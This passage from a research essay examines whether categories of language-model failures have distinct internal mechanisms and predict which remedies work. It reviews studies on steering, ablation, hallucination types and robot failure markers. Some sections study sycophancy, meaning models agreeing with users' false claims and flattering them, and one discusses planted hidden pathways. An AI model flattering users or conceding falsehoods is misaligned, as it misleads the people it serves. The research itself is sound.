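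The musings also show how easily a researcher can miss damage. A standard check for repetitive loops flagged none of the 96 answers at +500. But under a stricter test, which allowed no repeated five-word sequence and required varied wording, only 12 passed, compared with 89 without steering. In Gemma-2-2B, steering a similar feature at a strength of −200 produced coherent text. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, while the share in which the model called itself "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. An effect matrix has columns only for the categories the investigator thought of, so someone has to read the answers as well.

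At least two more columns are worth adding, one for questions the model previously answered correctly and one for tasks unrelated to any of the categories. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measures side effects by dividing the rise in the probability of the target word by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, this ratio was 0.84 at the layer Billa's method recommended and 0.094 at the middle layer, where people often steer by default.

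### Sycophantic agreement and praise

The clearest positive case comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), although the researchers defined its categories in advance instead of finding them by clustering. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy. The paper studies three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user excessively. Agreeing with a true claim is not a failure, so a repair for the first behaviour shouldn't remove it.

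They built nine datasets from arithmetic problems and simple statements, such as which country a city is in. In each, they independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the answer contained praise. To exclude honest mistakes, they kept only questions that the model could answer without the user's claim. It had to give the right answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts, and that answer had to be clearly more likely than any other.

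Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activation of answers without it from the average of answers with it. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, but their cosine similarity fell from about 0.99 to about 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise was distinct throughout. The researchers recognised that this geometry did not establish separate causes, so they added each direction to the activations on held-out questions and measured all three behaviours.

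The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points. The last column shows whichever of the other two behaviours changed more.

| Model | Direction | Change in its own behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| | True agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
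| | True agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| | True agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

In all nine rows, the intended effect was at least three times the largest side effect. These figures are averages, and the effects differed widely between layers. A layer counted as selective if steering there changed the intended behaviour by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as the other behaviours. Between 11% and 63% of layers qualified, depending on the model and behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, steering also remained selective after the directions of the other two behaviours were removed from the activations.

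The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is good, but the evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker than the table suggests. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so the researchers steered false agreement up and true agreement down. A single mechanism controlling how readily the model agrees could produce the same apparent double dissociation. Turning it up would increase only false agreement, because true agreement was already near its maximum, and turning it down would reduce only true agreement, because false agreement was already near zero.

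A harder set of 2,451 questions about common misconceptions avoids this problem. Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering against false agreement lowered false agreement by 4.5 points and true agreement by 0.2. Steering towards true agreement raised true agreement by 2.9 points and false agreement by 0.9. A single setting that controlled both kinds of agreement would not easily produce this pattern, because each intervention mostly changed the behaviour it targeted, even when that behaviour was the rarer one. The effects are small, though, and come from one layer of one model.

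The results were mixed in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing a false assumption. Steering towards false agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards true agreement. But the two directions hardly differed in how much they increased the number of times the model changed its position (0.14 for false agreement and 0.10 for true agreement).

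Vennemeyer and colleagues compared their classifiers with random labels, but they report no steering along random directions of equal size and no test of unrelated abilities. They measured praise by having the model complete the words "you are" with an adjective, which is quite different from observing whether it flatters someone unprompted. They acknowledge that praise still needs a realistic benchmark and that they tested only linear directions.

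### Discovered clusters with mechanisms of their own

Interventions on discovered clusters are rarer. The best example is *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026), which clusters the different ways a model continues the same prompt. The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer each of 300 ambiguous questions 500 times. They described every answer with two vectors, one for its meaning and one for its mechanism. The mechanism vector estimates how much each transcoder feature in the prompt raised or lowered the model's scores for the words of the answer.

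Their algorithm chooses clusters for each prompt by minimising

L = H + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂

D₁ measures how far answers lie from the centre of their cluster in meaning, and D₂ does the same for the mechanism vectors. H, the entropy of the cluster sizes, penalises finer divisions of the answers. The algorithm starts with one cluster and splits it when the reduction in distance outweighs the increase in H. It can also remove a cluster that no longer reduces distance enough to justify the entropy it adds. The researchers set β₁ and β₂, which control how many clusters appear and whether meaning or mechanism counts for more.

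To test a cluster, Cho and colleagues picked the answer closest to its centre and took the five or ten features with the largest estimated effects on that answer. They then scaled those features in the prompt, from switching them off to doubling them, and measured the model's scores for the cluster's answers. If a feature worked against the answer, they reversed the change. If the features matter, the scores should rise with the strength of the intervention.

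Across nine settings, the average correlation between intervention strength and score was about 0.2 to 0.4. It dropped to 0.1 to 0.2 when a random member of the same cluster replaced the central one, and to between −0.13 and 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone. In one typical setting, suppressing the central member's features lowered the score by 1.80 and amplifying them raised it by 0.63. With meaning-only clusters, both changes lowered the score, by 0.38 and 0.51 respectively. One answer's features evidently did not affect the other answers in those clusters in the same direction.

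The correlations are modest, and some success was likely because the method groups answers by the features that appear to raise their scores, then tests whether changing those features actually raises them. The test is still useful because the estimates rely on a linear approximation, and it confirms that they are informative.

But the main results cover only the diagonal of the effect matrix, which is how each intervention changes its own cluster's scores relative to the whole vocabulary. If the features that favour one cluster also favoured the others, these results would look the same. Testing for this would be easy, because each intervention already runs on a prompt whose other clusters are known.

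The clusters also mix right and wrong answers, so they are not categories of failure. When asked who sang "If God was one of us", the model named many different artists. At the coarsest level, the algorithm sorted these answers into solo artists with bold formatting, bands with added detail, and solo artists with plain formatting. The names varied widely within each group, so the clusters followed the style of the answers more than their factual content. An investigator could use the same method on wrong answers alone, but would then also need the controls for wording.

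### The medical errors that steering did not correct

Liu's study of medical questions shows that a negative result can be hard to interpret. Overthinking, in which long reasoning leads the model to wrong answers on questions it usually gets right, was partly detectable from the activations. A probe separated these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing "other" would have been right 66.7% of the time. The probe correctly classified 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking ones, for a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.

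Twenty-nine steering configurations failed to improve Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. They included steering with directions taken from category averages, from probe weights, and from the end of the question, as well as steering at several layers at once. On the 1,273 test questions, the main targeted method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Adding the component that the error categories shared reduced accuracy by 12.1 points.

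The steering code itself worked. In a positive control, Liu used it to steer the model towards refusing borderline requests, and refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50. Steering also changed 38% to 56% of the medical answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, but it introduced at least as many errors as it corrected.

Erasing the overthinking direction had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points, with 131 corrected answers and 177 new errors. Erasing ten random directions, one at a time, raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The model therefore seems to use something along the overthinking direction. However, whitening the activations before erasing the direction gave a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

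There are at least three ways to read these results.

Overthinking appears to have no mechanism of its own. The category describes how often the model succeeds, and a model that usually answers a question correctly may get it wrong for many unrelated reasons. In Liu's analysis, only about 12% of the overthinking direction was specific to that category. The rest lay along a direction that separates wrong answers from right ones in general. If overthinking has no mechanism of its own, no intervention will fix it without also affecting other errors.

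**The mechanism is entangled with ordinary reasoning.** The same direction may carry both the fault and information the model needs, so pushing along it does as much harm as good. The damage from erasure fits both this reading and the first, because erasing a direction the model needs for correct answers would lower accuracy whether or not that direction had anything to do with overthinking. Liu acknowledges that the data can't show which reading is right.

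**The intervention was the wrong kind.** All 29 configurations used directions fixed in advance. Some chose a direction based on the type of error they detected, but none adjusted the direction to the individual activation. Liu also trained a small neural network to calculate a different correction for each activation. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points, fixing 140 errors and introducing 104 (p = 0.025). Billa's work offers a possible explanation. It distinguishes concepts that a model doesn't yet represent at a given layer, concepts that it represents in a form simple steering can't use, and concepts that simple steering can change. In the second case, more flexible methods may be needed.

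To tell the three cases apart, Billa applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations and checks whether the right word comes out. For 24 simple concepts, this test was a good predictor of how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. On overthinking, Liu found that a similar test was right 58.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a trained probe. This gap points to the middle case, but the comparison is only suggestive because Billa's concepts each had a one-word answer, while Liu's medical answers involved long chains of reasoning.

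The second and third readings are compatible, since a flexible intervention might avoid the entangled part. The trained network is the best evidence for both, but its success doesn't refute the first reading, because it may have corrected all kinds of error equally. Sorting its 140 corrections and 104 new errors by category would help to decide between the readings. If it mostly corrected overthinking errors, that would support a distinct mechanism.

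Liu reports the effects of these experiments mainly as overall accuracy, so none of them produced a full effect matrix, and a selective repair is hard to detect. The model got about a third of the test questions wrong. If overthinking accounted for 31% of those errors, as it did in the training questions, it affected about 10% of all test questions. An intervention that corrected a fifth of these cases and caused no new errors would raise overall accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which is within the confidence interval of the main targeted method.

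### How a successful intervention can mislead

An intervention can also produce the right answer by a route the model never normally uses. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the second hidden unit is always zero, although changing it would affect the output. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. A researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5, which would make the units (5, 0, 5).

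Copying the third unit from the second run works, as it should, but so does copying the activation along the direction halfway between the first two units. The second intervention changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. It moves information about the input from the first unit, which has no effect of its own, into the second unit, which was dormant. A researcher who looked only at the output could conclude that the network normally uses this direction.

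Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of name-completion task as the "keys" audit. They looked for the signal that represents which name came first, and copied activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

| Copied from the eighth MLP layer | Reduction in preference |
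|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% |
| A learned direction | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that later layers can read | 13.5% |
| The part that later layers cannot read | 0% |

Copying everything had a small effect the wrong way, while copying one learned direction had a large effect the intended way. Removing the part of that direction that later layers cannot read eliminated most of the large effect, as the toy example would predict.

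Researchers dispute whether such a result is an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition would also class intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. It attributes the cases that Makelov and colleagues observed to how they trained and evaluated the directions. The toy example does depend on how one describes the network. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction the faithful one and turns the other two into the disconnected and dormant pair. They consider this less of a problem in real models, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

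Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general explanation. They prove that the effects of separately copying each orthogonal part of an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying a learned direction just before the output changed the model's verdict on film reviews about three times as much as copying the whole activation, so the rest of the activation must have cancelled roughly two thirds of that change.

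The training objective caused most of the excess. Researchers usually train such directions to make the desired answer as likely as possible, which favours directions whose effect the rest of the activation would normally cancel. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence of having found the mechanism. Directions calculated from average activations are less prone to this problem, because nobody chose them for their effect on the output.

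Steering can push activations outside their normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also make the model produce the expected answer through a "hidden pathway", which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines as any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour during an intervention.

Beiming Liu (2026; not the Liu who studied medical errors), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often this happens in language models with planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. On a task about gender, 81% to 100% of a trained intervention's successes came mainly through the planted pathways. The intervention still succeeded when it could not use the part of the activations that the model relied on. Because the pathways were planted, the figures don't show how common the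 problem is in ordinary models, but they do show that training an intervention tends to find such pathways when they exist.

This could produce a false double dissociation. Suppose arithmetic and chemistry failures share one fault, and an investigator trains a separate intervention to correct each group. Each intervention might activate a different dormant route, one that helps only with arithmetic and another only with chemistry. The effect matrix would then look like the first invented example. Both repairs might still be useful, since a repair does not have to follow the model's usual route, but they would not show what caused the failures.

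Three checks make this less likely. The first is to copy the whole activation from a successful attempt at the same question into the failed one, at the same layer and at matching points in the text. If this corrects 15% of the failures and a learned direction corrects 50%, most of the direction's effect needs another explanation. The second is to compare the altered activations, including their length and the activity of individual units, with those from ordinary correct answers. Beiming Liu's test of this general kind looks for unusual activity later in the network. It detected successes produced by the wrong mechanism (AUC 0.82 to 1.00), provided that the mechanism caused unusual activity in individual units. The third is to repeat the effect matrix with another kind of intervention, such as ablation instead of steering.

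### When ablation and steering disagree

Ablation and steering may give different answers even when both work as intended. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) audited SAEs trained on a small artificial network whose true features were known. Researchers often accept an SAE feature as a match for a concept if the two directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 true features had such a match, but two of the matching SAE features never became active when the true feature was present, despite cosine similarities above 0.999. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 3 of 18 matches were inactive in the same way.

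The two failures in the good SAE occurred because the network stored some pairs of features as opposite ends of one direction, and the SAE learned a single feature for each pair. SAE features can't be negative, so this feature was active for one end and inactive for the other, where removing it changed nothing. In five such pairs, pushing the activations along the same direction, with the right sign, still changed the intended output more than 100 times as much as the other outputs.

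Bal defines specificity as the change in the target divided by the average change in everything else. For the good SAE, median specificity under ablation was about 134, although values this high are a product of the simple network. A small check on GPT-2 found suitable SAE features for only seven of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was inactive. That is too few matches to tell how common the problem is in real models.

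A zero in an effect matrix can arise in at least two ways. If the investigator removes a feature and the failures in category B remain, the feature may have been active without affecting them, or it may have been inactive. The investigator can tell which by recording how often the feature was active in each category. If it was inactive, the investigator can steer along its direction, with both positive and negative signs, before concluding that category B does not depend on it.

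## Testing whether the category predicts anything useful

Clusters of failures may still be useful when an investigator can't show what causes them. If new failures in cluster A usually respond to one remedy and those in cluster B to another, the clusters are worth keeping. To pass this test, a category has to predict something about new failures that wasn't used to form the category, and predict it better than information that is easier to get.

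The last condition, that the category must improve on predictions made from simpler information, is most often left out. A cluster of chemistry failures may well predict that looking up a fact will help, but so does the word "molar" in the question. Simpler information also includes the question's topic and length, the probability the model gave its own answer, and the score of a correctness probe trained only to tell right answers from wrong ones.

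Three outcomes make good targets:

- which remedy works, for example supplying a document, asking the model to redo its steps, or steering;
- whether resampling helps, meaning that the right answer turns up when the model tries the same question again;
- whether the failure recurs when someone rewords the question.

Resampling and rewording mainly measure how persistent a failure is. They don't show which remedy to choose, because category A's failures may be easier to fix than category B's with any remedy.

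### How much sorting is worth

Suppose there are 600 failures in A and 400 in B, and each failure can receive only one of two remedies.

| | Fixed in A | Fixed in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy 1 for everything | 300 (50%) | 40 (10%) | 340 |
| Remedy 2 for everything | 60 (10%) | 160 (40%) | 220 |
| Remedy 1 for A, remedy 2 for B | 300 | 160 | 460 |

Perfect sorting fixes 120 more failures than the best single remedy. Real sorting makes mistakes. If it puts a share p of each category in the right place, the number fixed is

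p × 460 + (1 − p) × 100 = 100 + 360p

where 100 is the result of giving every failure the wrong remedy. Sorting with 80% accuracy fixes 388. It breaks even with remedy 1 alone at p = 240/360, or about 67%, and below that it does harm. A sorter with 65% accuracy beats always guessing A, which is right 60% of the time, yet it fixes only 334 failures.

A sorter that gives probabilities can avoid this loss. If a failure has probability q of belonging to A, remedy 1 fixes it with probability 0.1 + 0.4q and remedy 2 with probability 0.4 − 0.3q. Remedy 2 is more likely to work only when q is below 3/7, which means the failure is more than about 57% likely to belong to B. If the probabilities are accurate, choosing the remedy this way never does worse on average than always using remedy 1.

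Running both remedies on every failure in the confirmation set lets the investigator count how many failures any sorting rule would have fixed, including a rule based on topic alone. If sorting by topic fixes 380 failures and sorting by cluster fixes 388, the clusters add eight repairs. The investigator should also count the correct answers that each remedy spoils, since in real use nobody knows beforehand which answers are wrong.

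Even perfect sorting doesn't help if the same intervention is best for both clusters, as in the second effect matrix of the previous section, where intervention 1 did better on every failure. Sorting also matters less when answers are easy to check, as with code that has to pass tests. Trying both interventions would then fix at least 460 failures, and the only benefit of sorting would be avoiding a second attempt.

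### What activations add to cheaper signals

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) present a good design for comparing activations with information that is easier to obtain, in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They predicted only whether an answer was wrong, but the same steps would work for predicting a category of failure.

The researchers used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, a model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The other used multiple-choice questions. For each task, they collected five kinds of information that don't require activations: the answer itself, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They trained one classifier on each kind and another to combine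 the five scores. Then they added a sixth score, from a classifier trained on activations, and measured how much the AUC rose on the same held-out data.

| Model and task | Without activations | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
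| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains were reliably above zero. Activations on their own had their highest AUC, 0.944, in the recall task, but they added the least there. The catalogue number alone gave an AUC of 0.983 in that task.

The gain also depends on how good the baseline is. Llama often explained its multiple-choice answers, but the original baseline included only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline rose from 0.747 to 0.769 and the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the generation signals made activations look more useful, even though the combined prediction got worse. Li and colleagues required the baseline to score no more than 0.02 below any of its five parts, to guard against combining them badly.

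For clusters of failures, the baseline would predict whether a remedy works from topic, length, confidence and the correctness probe. The investigator would then add the cluster label to see whether it improves the prediction. Before adding the label, I would add the failure's position on the line between the two cluster centres. If the position predicts the outcome and the label doesn't improve the prediction further, the clusters only divide a useful continuous scale in two.

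### Hallucinations with and without the knowledge

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but failed to produce it. Changing the activations might help in the second case but should not help in the first. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into two categories on this basis, using the model's behaviour to define them, without clustering.

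The researchers put factual questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and collected six answers to each question, five of them generated with some randomness. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the models got about two thirds of the questions right all six times and about 30% wrong all six times. The researchers treated the questions a model always got wrong as gaps in its knowledge, and set aside the few it got right only some of the time.

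To find hallucinations that occur despite knowledge, the researchers changed the prompts for questions the model had answered correctly six times. Some prompts told the model to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and some contained typos and hints that a mediocre result would do. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after being told to be truthful and accurate. Depending on the model and prompt, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions they had known and 7% to 14% of those in a second question set.

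The researchers tried to correct the hallucinations by steering the model. For each category, they computed the direction from the average activation of its hallucinations to the average for correct answers, and added it at 48 attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). The table gives the share of held-out TriviaQA hallucinations that this corrected, as a range over four kinds of prompt.

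| Model | Without knowledge | Despite knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.7–6.6% | 18.1–21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7–7.5% | 13.4–16.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.2–7.4% | 13.6–18.5% |

Simhi and colleagues report that steering reduced hallucinations that occur despite knowledge by up to 22%, and other hallucinations by less than 8%. They argue that this difference validates their categories, because steering adds no facts and so can succeed only where the model already has the knowledge.

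That argument could be circular. If successful steering proves that the model had the knowledge, then it can't also be a discovery that steering works better when the model has the knowledge. The model may have known the answers for the 5% to 7% of corrected hallucinations in the "without knowledge" column, as the researchers' premise implies, in which case the labels are wrong. Steering could also have produced the right answers by luck, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Failed steering is also weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model may encode a fact that it consistently fails to produce.

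The result holds even without the word "knowledge". The labels came from the model's answers to ordinary prompts, and the effect of steering was measured separately on held-out questions. The labels therefore predict whether a remedy will work, since steering is roughly two to four times as likely to work on a hallucination if the model gets the question right under other prompts.

This result is less useful than it looks. By definition, the "despite knowledge" category contains questions that the model got right six times out of six under a slightly different prompt. Almost any disturbance might restore the correct answer, so steering needs to be compared with random pushes of the same size. Returning to that prompt would probably fix more of these failures than steering did. The two categories also had different steering directions, so some of the difference between them may come from the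 directions rather than the failures. Showing that the categories help choose a remedy would also require a second remedy that works better on the other category, such as supplying a document, which this experiment did not include.

The researchers also divided the hallucinations despite knowledge by how certain the model was. Between 9% and 43% of them passed the threshold for high certainty, depending on the model, question set and measure. These seemed to recur more under different prompts. On the second question set, Llama's high-certainty hallucinations under two prompts had an average Jaccard similarity of 26%, compared with 5% for same-sized random subsets of its hallucinations. But selecting by any fixed property would have a similar effect. For example, the hallucinations with the longest questions under each prompt would also overlap more than random subsets. A better test would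 check whether certainty predicts which hallucinations from one prompt recur under another, and whether the category adds any predictive power to the certainty score used to define it.

### Semantic illusions, confabulations and admitted doubt

People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, borrow the term for one of three categories of wrong answer. They assign the categories by asking the question again in up to 30 other wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings:

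- A semantic illusion is a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right in at least one of these variations.
- A confabulation is a wrong answer to a question that the model never gets right and never expresses doubt about.
- Expressed uncertainty covers questions that the model never gets right but at least once admits it may not know.

These categories are again behavioural, and they depend on which variations the researchers try. With three plain instructions, 62% of wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding a fourth instruction that allowed "I don't know" changed the shares to 64%, 4% and 32%, so most confabulations turned into expressed uncertainty without any change in the model.

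Kim and colleagues then evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For correction, they measured the share of detected errors each method fixed.

- **Methods that estimate uncertainty** corrected 29.5% of semantic illusions, 3.9% of confabulations and no cases of expressed uncertainty.
- **Methods that take account of variation between prompts** did best of all on semantic illusions and corrected almost no confabulations.
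- **Methods that act while the model is writing, or check the answer afterwards,** also corrected few confabulations or none.
- **Methods that add outside knowledge** corrected about 20% of confabulations. Even they did better on semantic illusions.

The benefit of sorting is less clear than the contrast suggests. When methods are grouped by when they act, adding outside knowledge worked best for both kinds of hallucination. Someone choosing between those groups would use the same remedy for both, so sorting would only save unnecessary lookups. Sorting could fix more answers if prompt-based methods are in fact better for semantic illusions, but each of these groups contains only two or three methods.

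This test may also be circular. A confabulation is defined as an error that no rewording corrects, so one would expect prompt-based remedies to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods received only the original question, never the variations or the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. This rules out leakage of the labels, but the two measurements still aren't independent, because the label records whether the model succeeded in many further attempts, and most remedies amount to one more attempt by the same model. The result for methods that supply outside knowledge is the least circular, since they give the model something that the relabelling did not.

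An obvious, simpler predictor to compare with the category is the share of variations that the model gets right. For a typical semantic illusion, this share was only 13% in Llama and 17% in Gemma, close to the 0% that defines a confabulation. If each variation independently had a 13% chance of success, ten variations would all fail about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25), and the illusion would count as a confabulation. Kim and colleagues recommend about ten variations because the resulting labels agree well with those from all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They also describe the confabulation rate as an upper bound, since more variations can only reduce the number of questions that the model never gets right.

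### Reading the type of error from activations

Assigning labels like these requires many extra answers and a reference answer to check them against, and neither is available when a user asks a new question. A classifier that could predict the label from the activations of a single answer would therefore be useful. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had already found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that this is partly possible.

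The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions into five types by the pattern of answers. The model either refused to answer at least half the time, was right at least half the time, repeated one wrong answer at least half the time, switched between a right and a wrong answer, or gave more than ten different answers. These types covered 96% of the errors of one Mistral model. They then trained probes to recognise each type from the model's activations on one more answer, generated by always choosing the most likely token.

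| Type of error | AUC across four models |
|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.85–0.88 |
| Usually right | 0.81–0.88 |
| Repeats one wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |
| Wavers between two answers | 0.61–0.68 |
| Gives many different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The probes did worst on repeated wrong answers, which are closest to confabulation and where a warning would be most useful. They did best on scattered answers, but a simpler signal, the answer's probability, may be enough to detect those, because a model that would spread its answers over ten alternatives usually gives a low probability to the one it writes. These AUCs are for probes alone, so they don't show how much activations add, which is the question Li and colleagues asked.

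Orgad and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which a correctness probe scored all 30 answers to a question and they kept the highest-scoring one. In the Mistral model, this barely helped where the model was already mostly right, but it raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points for some types in which the model showed no preference for the right answer. The type of error therefore predicted how much the remedy helped, though this is partly guaranteed by the definitions, because choosing among 30 answers can't help if none is right and can't help much if nearly all are.

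Their correctness probes transferred poorly to other tasks. A probe trained on one of ten datasets usually scored above chance on another, but rarely better than a measure based on the model's token probabilities. Probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. An investigator should therefore expect to test a category's predictive value separately for each kind of task.

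### Does shared failure geometry predict which repairs transfer?

Simulated robots allow a cleaner test because the simulator records whether each attempt succeeded. Miao, Kim and colleagues asked whether a repair fitted to one task's failures also works on another task with similar failures (*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, 2026). Their categories were the tasks themselves, such as putting a moka pot on a stove, so these categories too were set in advance.

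The method builds a filter, called a conceptor, from the activations of a robot-control model. If R is the covariance matrix of the activations, the filter is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α sets how much the filter lets through. It multiplies a direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + α⁻²). With α = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its size and one with variance 0.1 keeps only 9%. The researchers fitted one filter to successful attempts and another to failures, then combined them so as to keep directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. Applying the combined filter while the robot acted raised the average success rate of one model on ten household tasks from 43% to as much as 80%.

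For the transfer test, they fitted the filter on one task and applied it to another. They measured how far the failures of the source task s overlap with those of the target task t by

overlap = tr(CₛCₜ) / tr(Cₛ²)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 for identical filters and 0 for filters with no directions in common. It correlated with the improvement on the target task, at r = 0.30 in the household benchmark and r = 0.49 in a second, more varied kitchen benchmark. The same measure for successful attempts did not correlate with it (below 0.13 in both).

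This is close to the test needed for clusters of failures, because the overlap was measured without using the improvement on the new task. But the prediction is weak. Overlap accounts for about 9% and 24% of the variance in improvement, based on the squared correlations. The reported p-values also seem to have been calculated as if every pair of tasks were independent. Ten tasks give 90 ordered pairs, and each task appears in 18 of them, so one unusual task could change the result considerably.

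Miao and colleagues conclude that shared failures, not shared successes, drive the transfer. Another possible explanation is that the overlap between successes varies too little across pairs of tasks to correlate with anything, since they describe the activations of successful attempts as clustering uniformly across tasks. Transfer also sometimes lowered the success rate. For closing a fridge, the best borrowed filter raised it by 7 points, but the second best lowered it by 20.

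A separate result shows why the simple baseline matters. A task's own filter tended to help more when the task's successes and failures overlapped more in activation space (a rank correlation of 0.59). But the filter also tended to help most on tasks where the robot had been doing badly, and the original success rate is known without looking at activations. A useful test would check whether overlap still predicts the improvement among tasks with similar original success rates.

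### Features that accompany a robot's failures

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* used the same ten household tasks to look for individual SAE features that accompany success or failure. The model, OpenVLA, succeeded in about half of its 500 attempts. SAE features predicted the outcome of held-out attempts with an AUC of 0.81, about the same as raw activations (0.80).

A warning is useful only if it arrives in time. The researchers therefore returned the simulator to earlier moments of each failed attempt and let the robot continue four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which it almost never recovered. Before that point, the AUC of the SAE features was 0.71. The threshold for raising an alarm then involves a trade-off:

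| Alarm threshold | Failures flagged in time | Successful attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 14% |

Whether any of these thresholds is worthwhile depends on how much harm failures do and how disruptive it is to stop the robot. Flagging 64% of successful attempts may be acceptable if stopping causes little disruption and a failure breaks things, but for most uses it would not be.

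The evidence for individual features is weaker, because a feature may respond to a difficult task rather than to failure itself. For each feature, the researchers took the 30 attempts in which it was most active and counted the successes. Four features tied for the strongest link to failure, with one success each. For three of them, all 30 attempts came from a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove, at which the robot succeeded only 12% of the time. If a feature only recognised this task, 30 of the task's 50 attempts would include at most one success about 3% of the time. A result that unlikely for any one feature could still occur by chance among the 2,048 features searched.

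The fourth feature is more interesting because its 30 attempts came from four tasks. In two of those tasks, high activity coincided with the robot stalling near a moka pot, but in another it coincided with the robot holding a mug near an open microwave, which is ordinary progress. One of the strongest success features was active while the robot put a book into its compartment and let go. That is nearly the definition of success at the task, so the feature gives little advance notice. The study describes its features as markers of success and failure, not causes, which seems right.

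### Prediction without a mechanism, and a mechanism without prediction

A marker of failure is enough for some uses. For example, a probe like Liu's for medical overthinking might still help decide when a model should abstain, even though steering along the same direction did not reliably correct errors.

The clusters in FLEx were also useful even though their mechanism was unknown, because they helped Avsian and colleagues choose which errors to explain. But the researchers never assigned the test questions to clusters, so their result doesn't show that a question's cluster predicts anything. One could test this by writing a separate explanation for each cluster and checking whether a question benefits more from its own cluster's explanation than from another's. Choosing one error per topic would be a suitable simple baseline for the original method.

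A prediction can fail when conditions change if the mechanism behind it is unknown. In the earlier example with code and history questions, a remedy fixed 60% of the failures in cluster A only because three quarters of them were about code. If users start asking more about history and code falls to a quarter of the cluster, the same remedy will fix 40%, even though the model hasn't changed. Anyone who relies on such a category should measure the remedies again on new failures, both periodically and after every update to the model.

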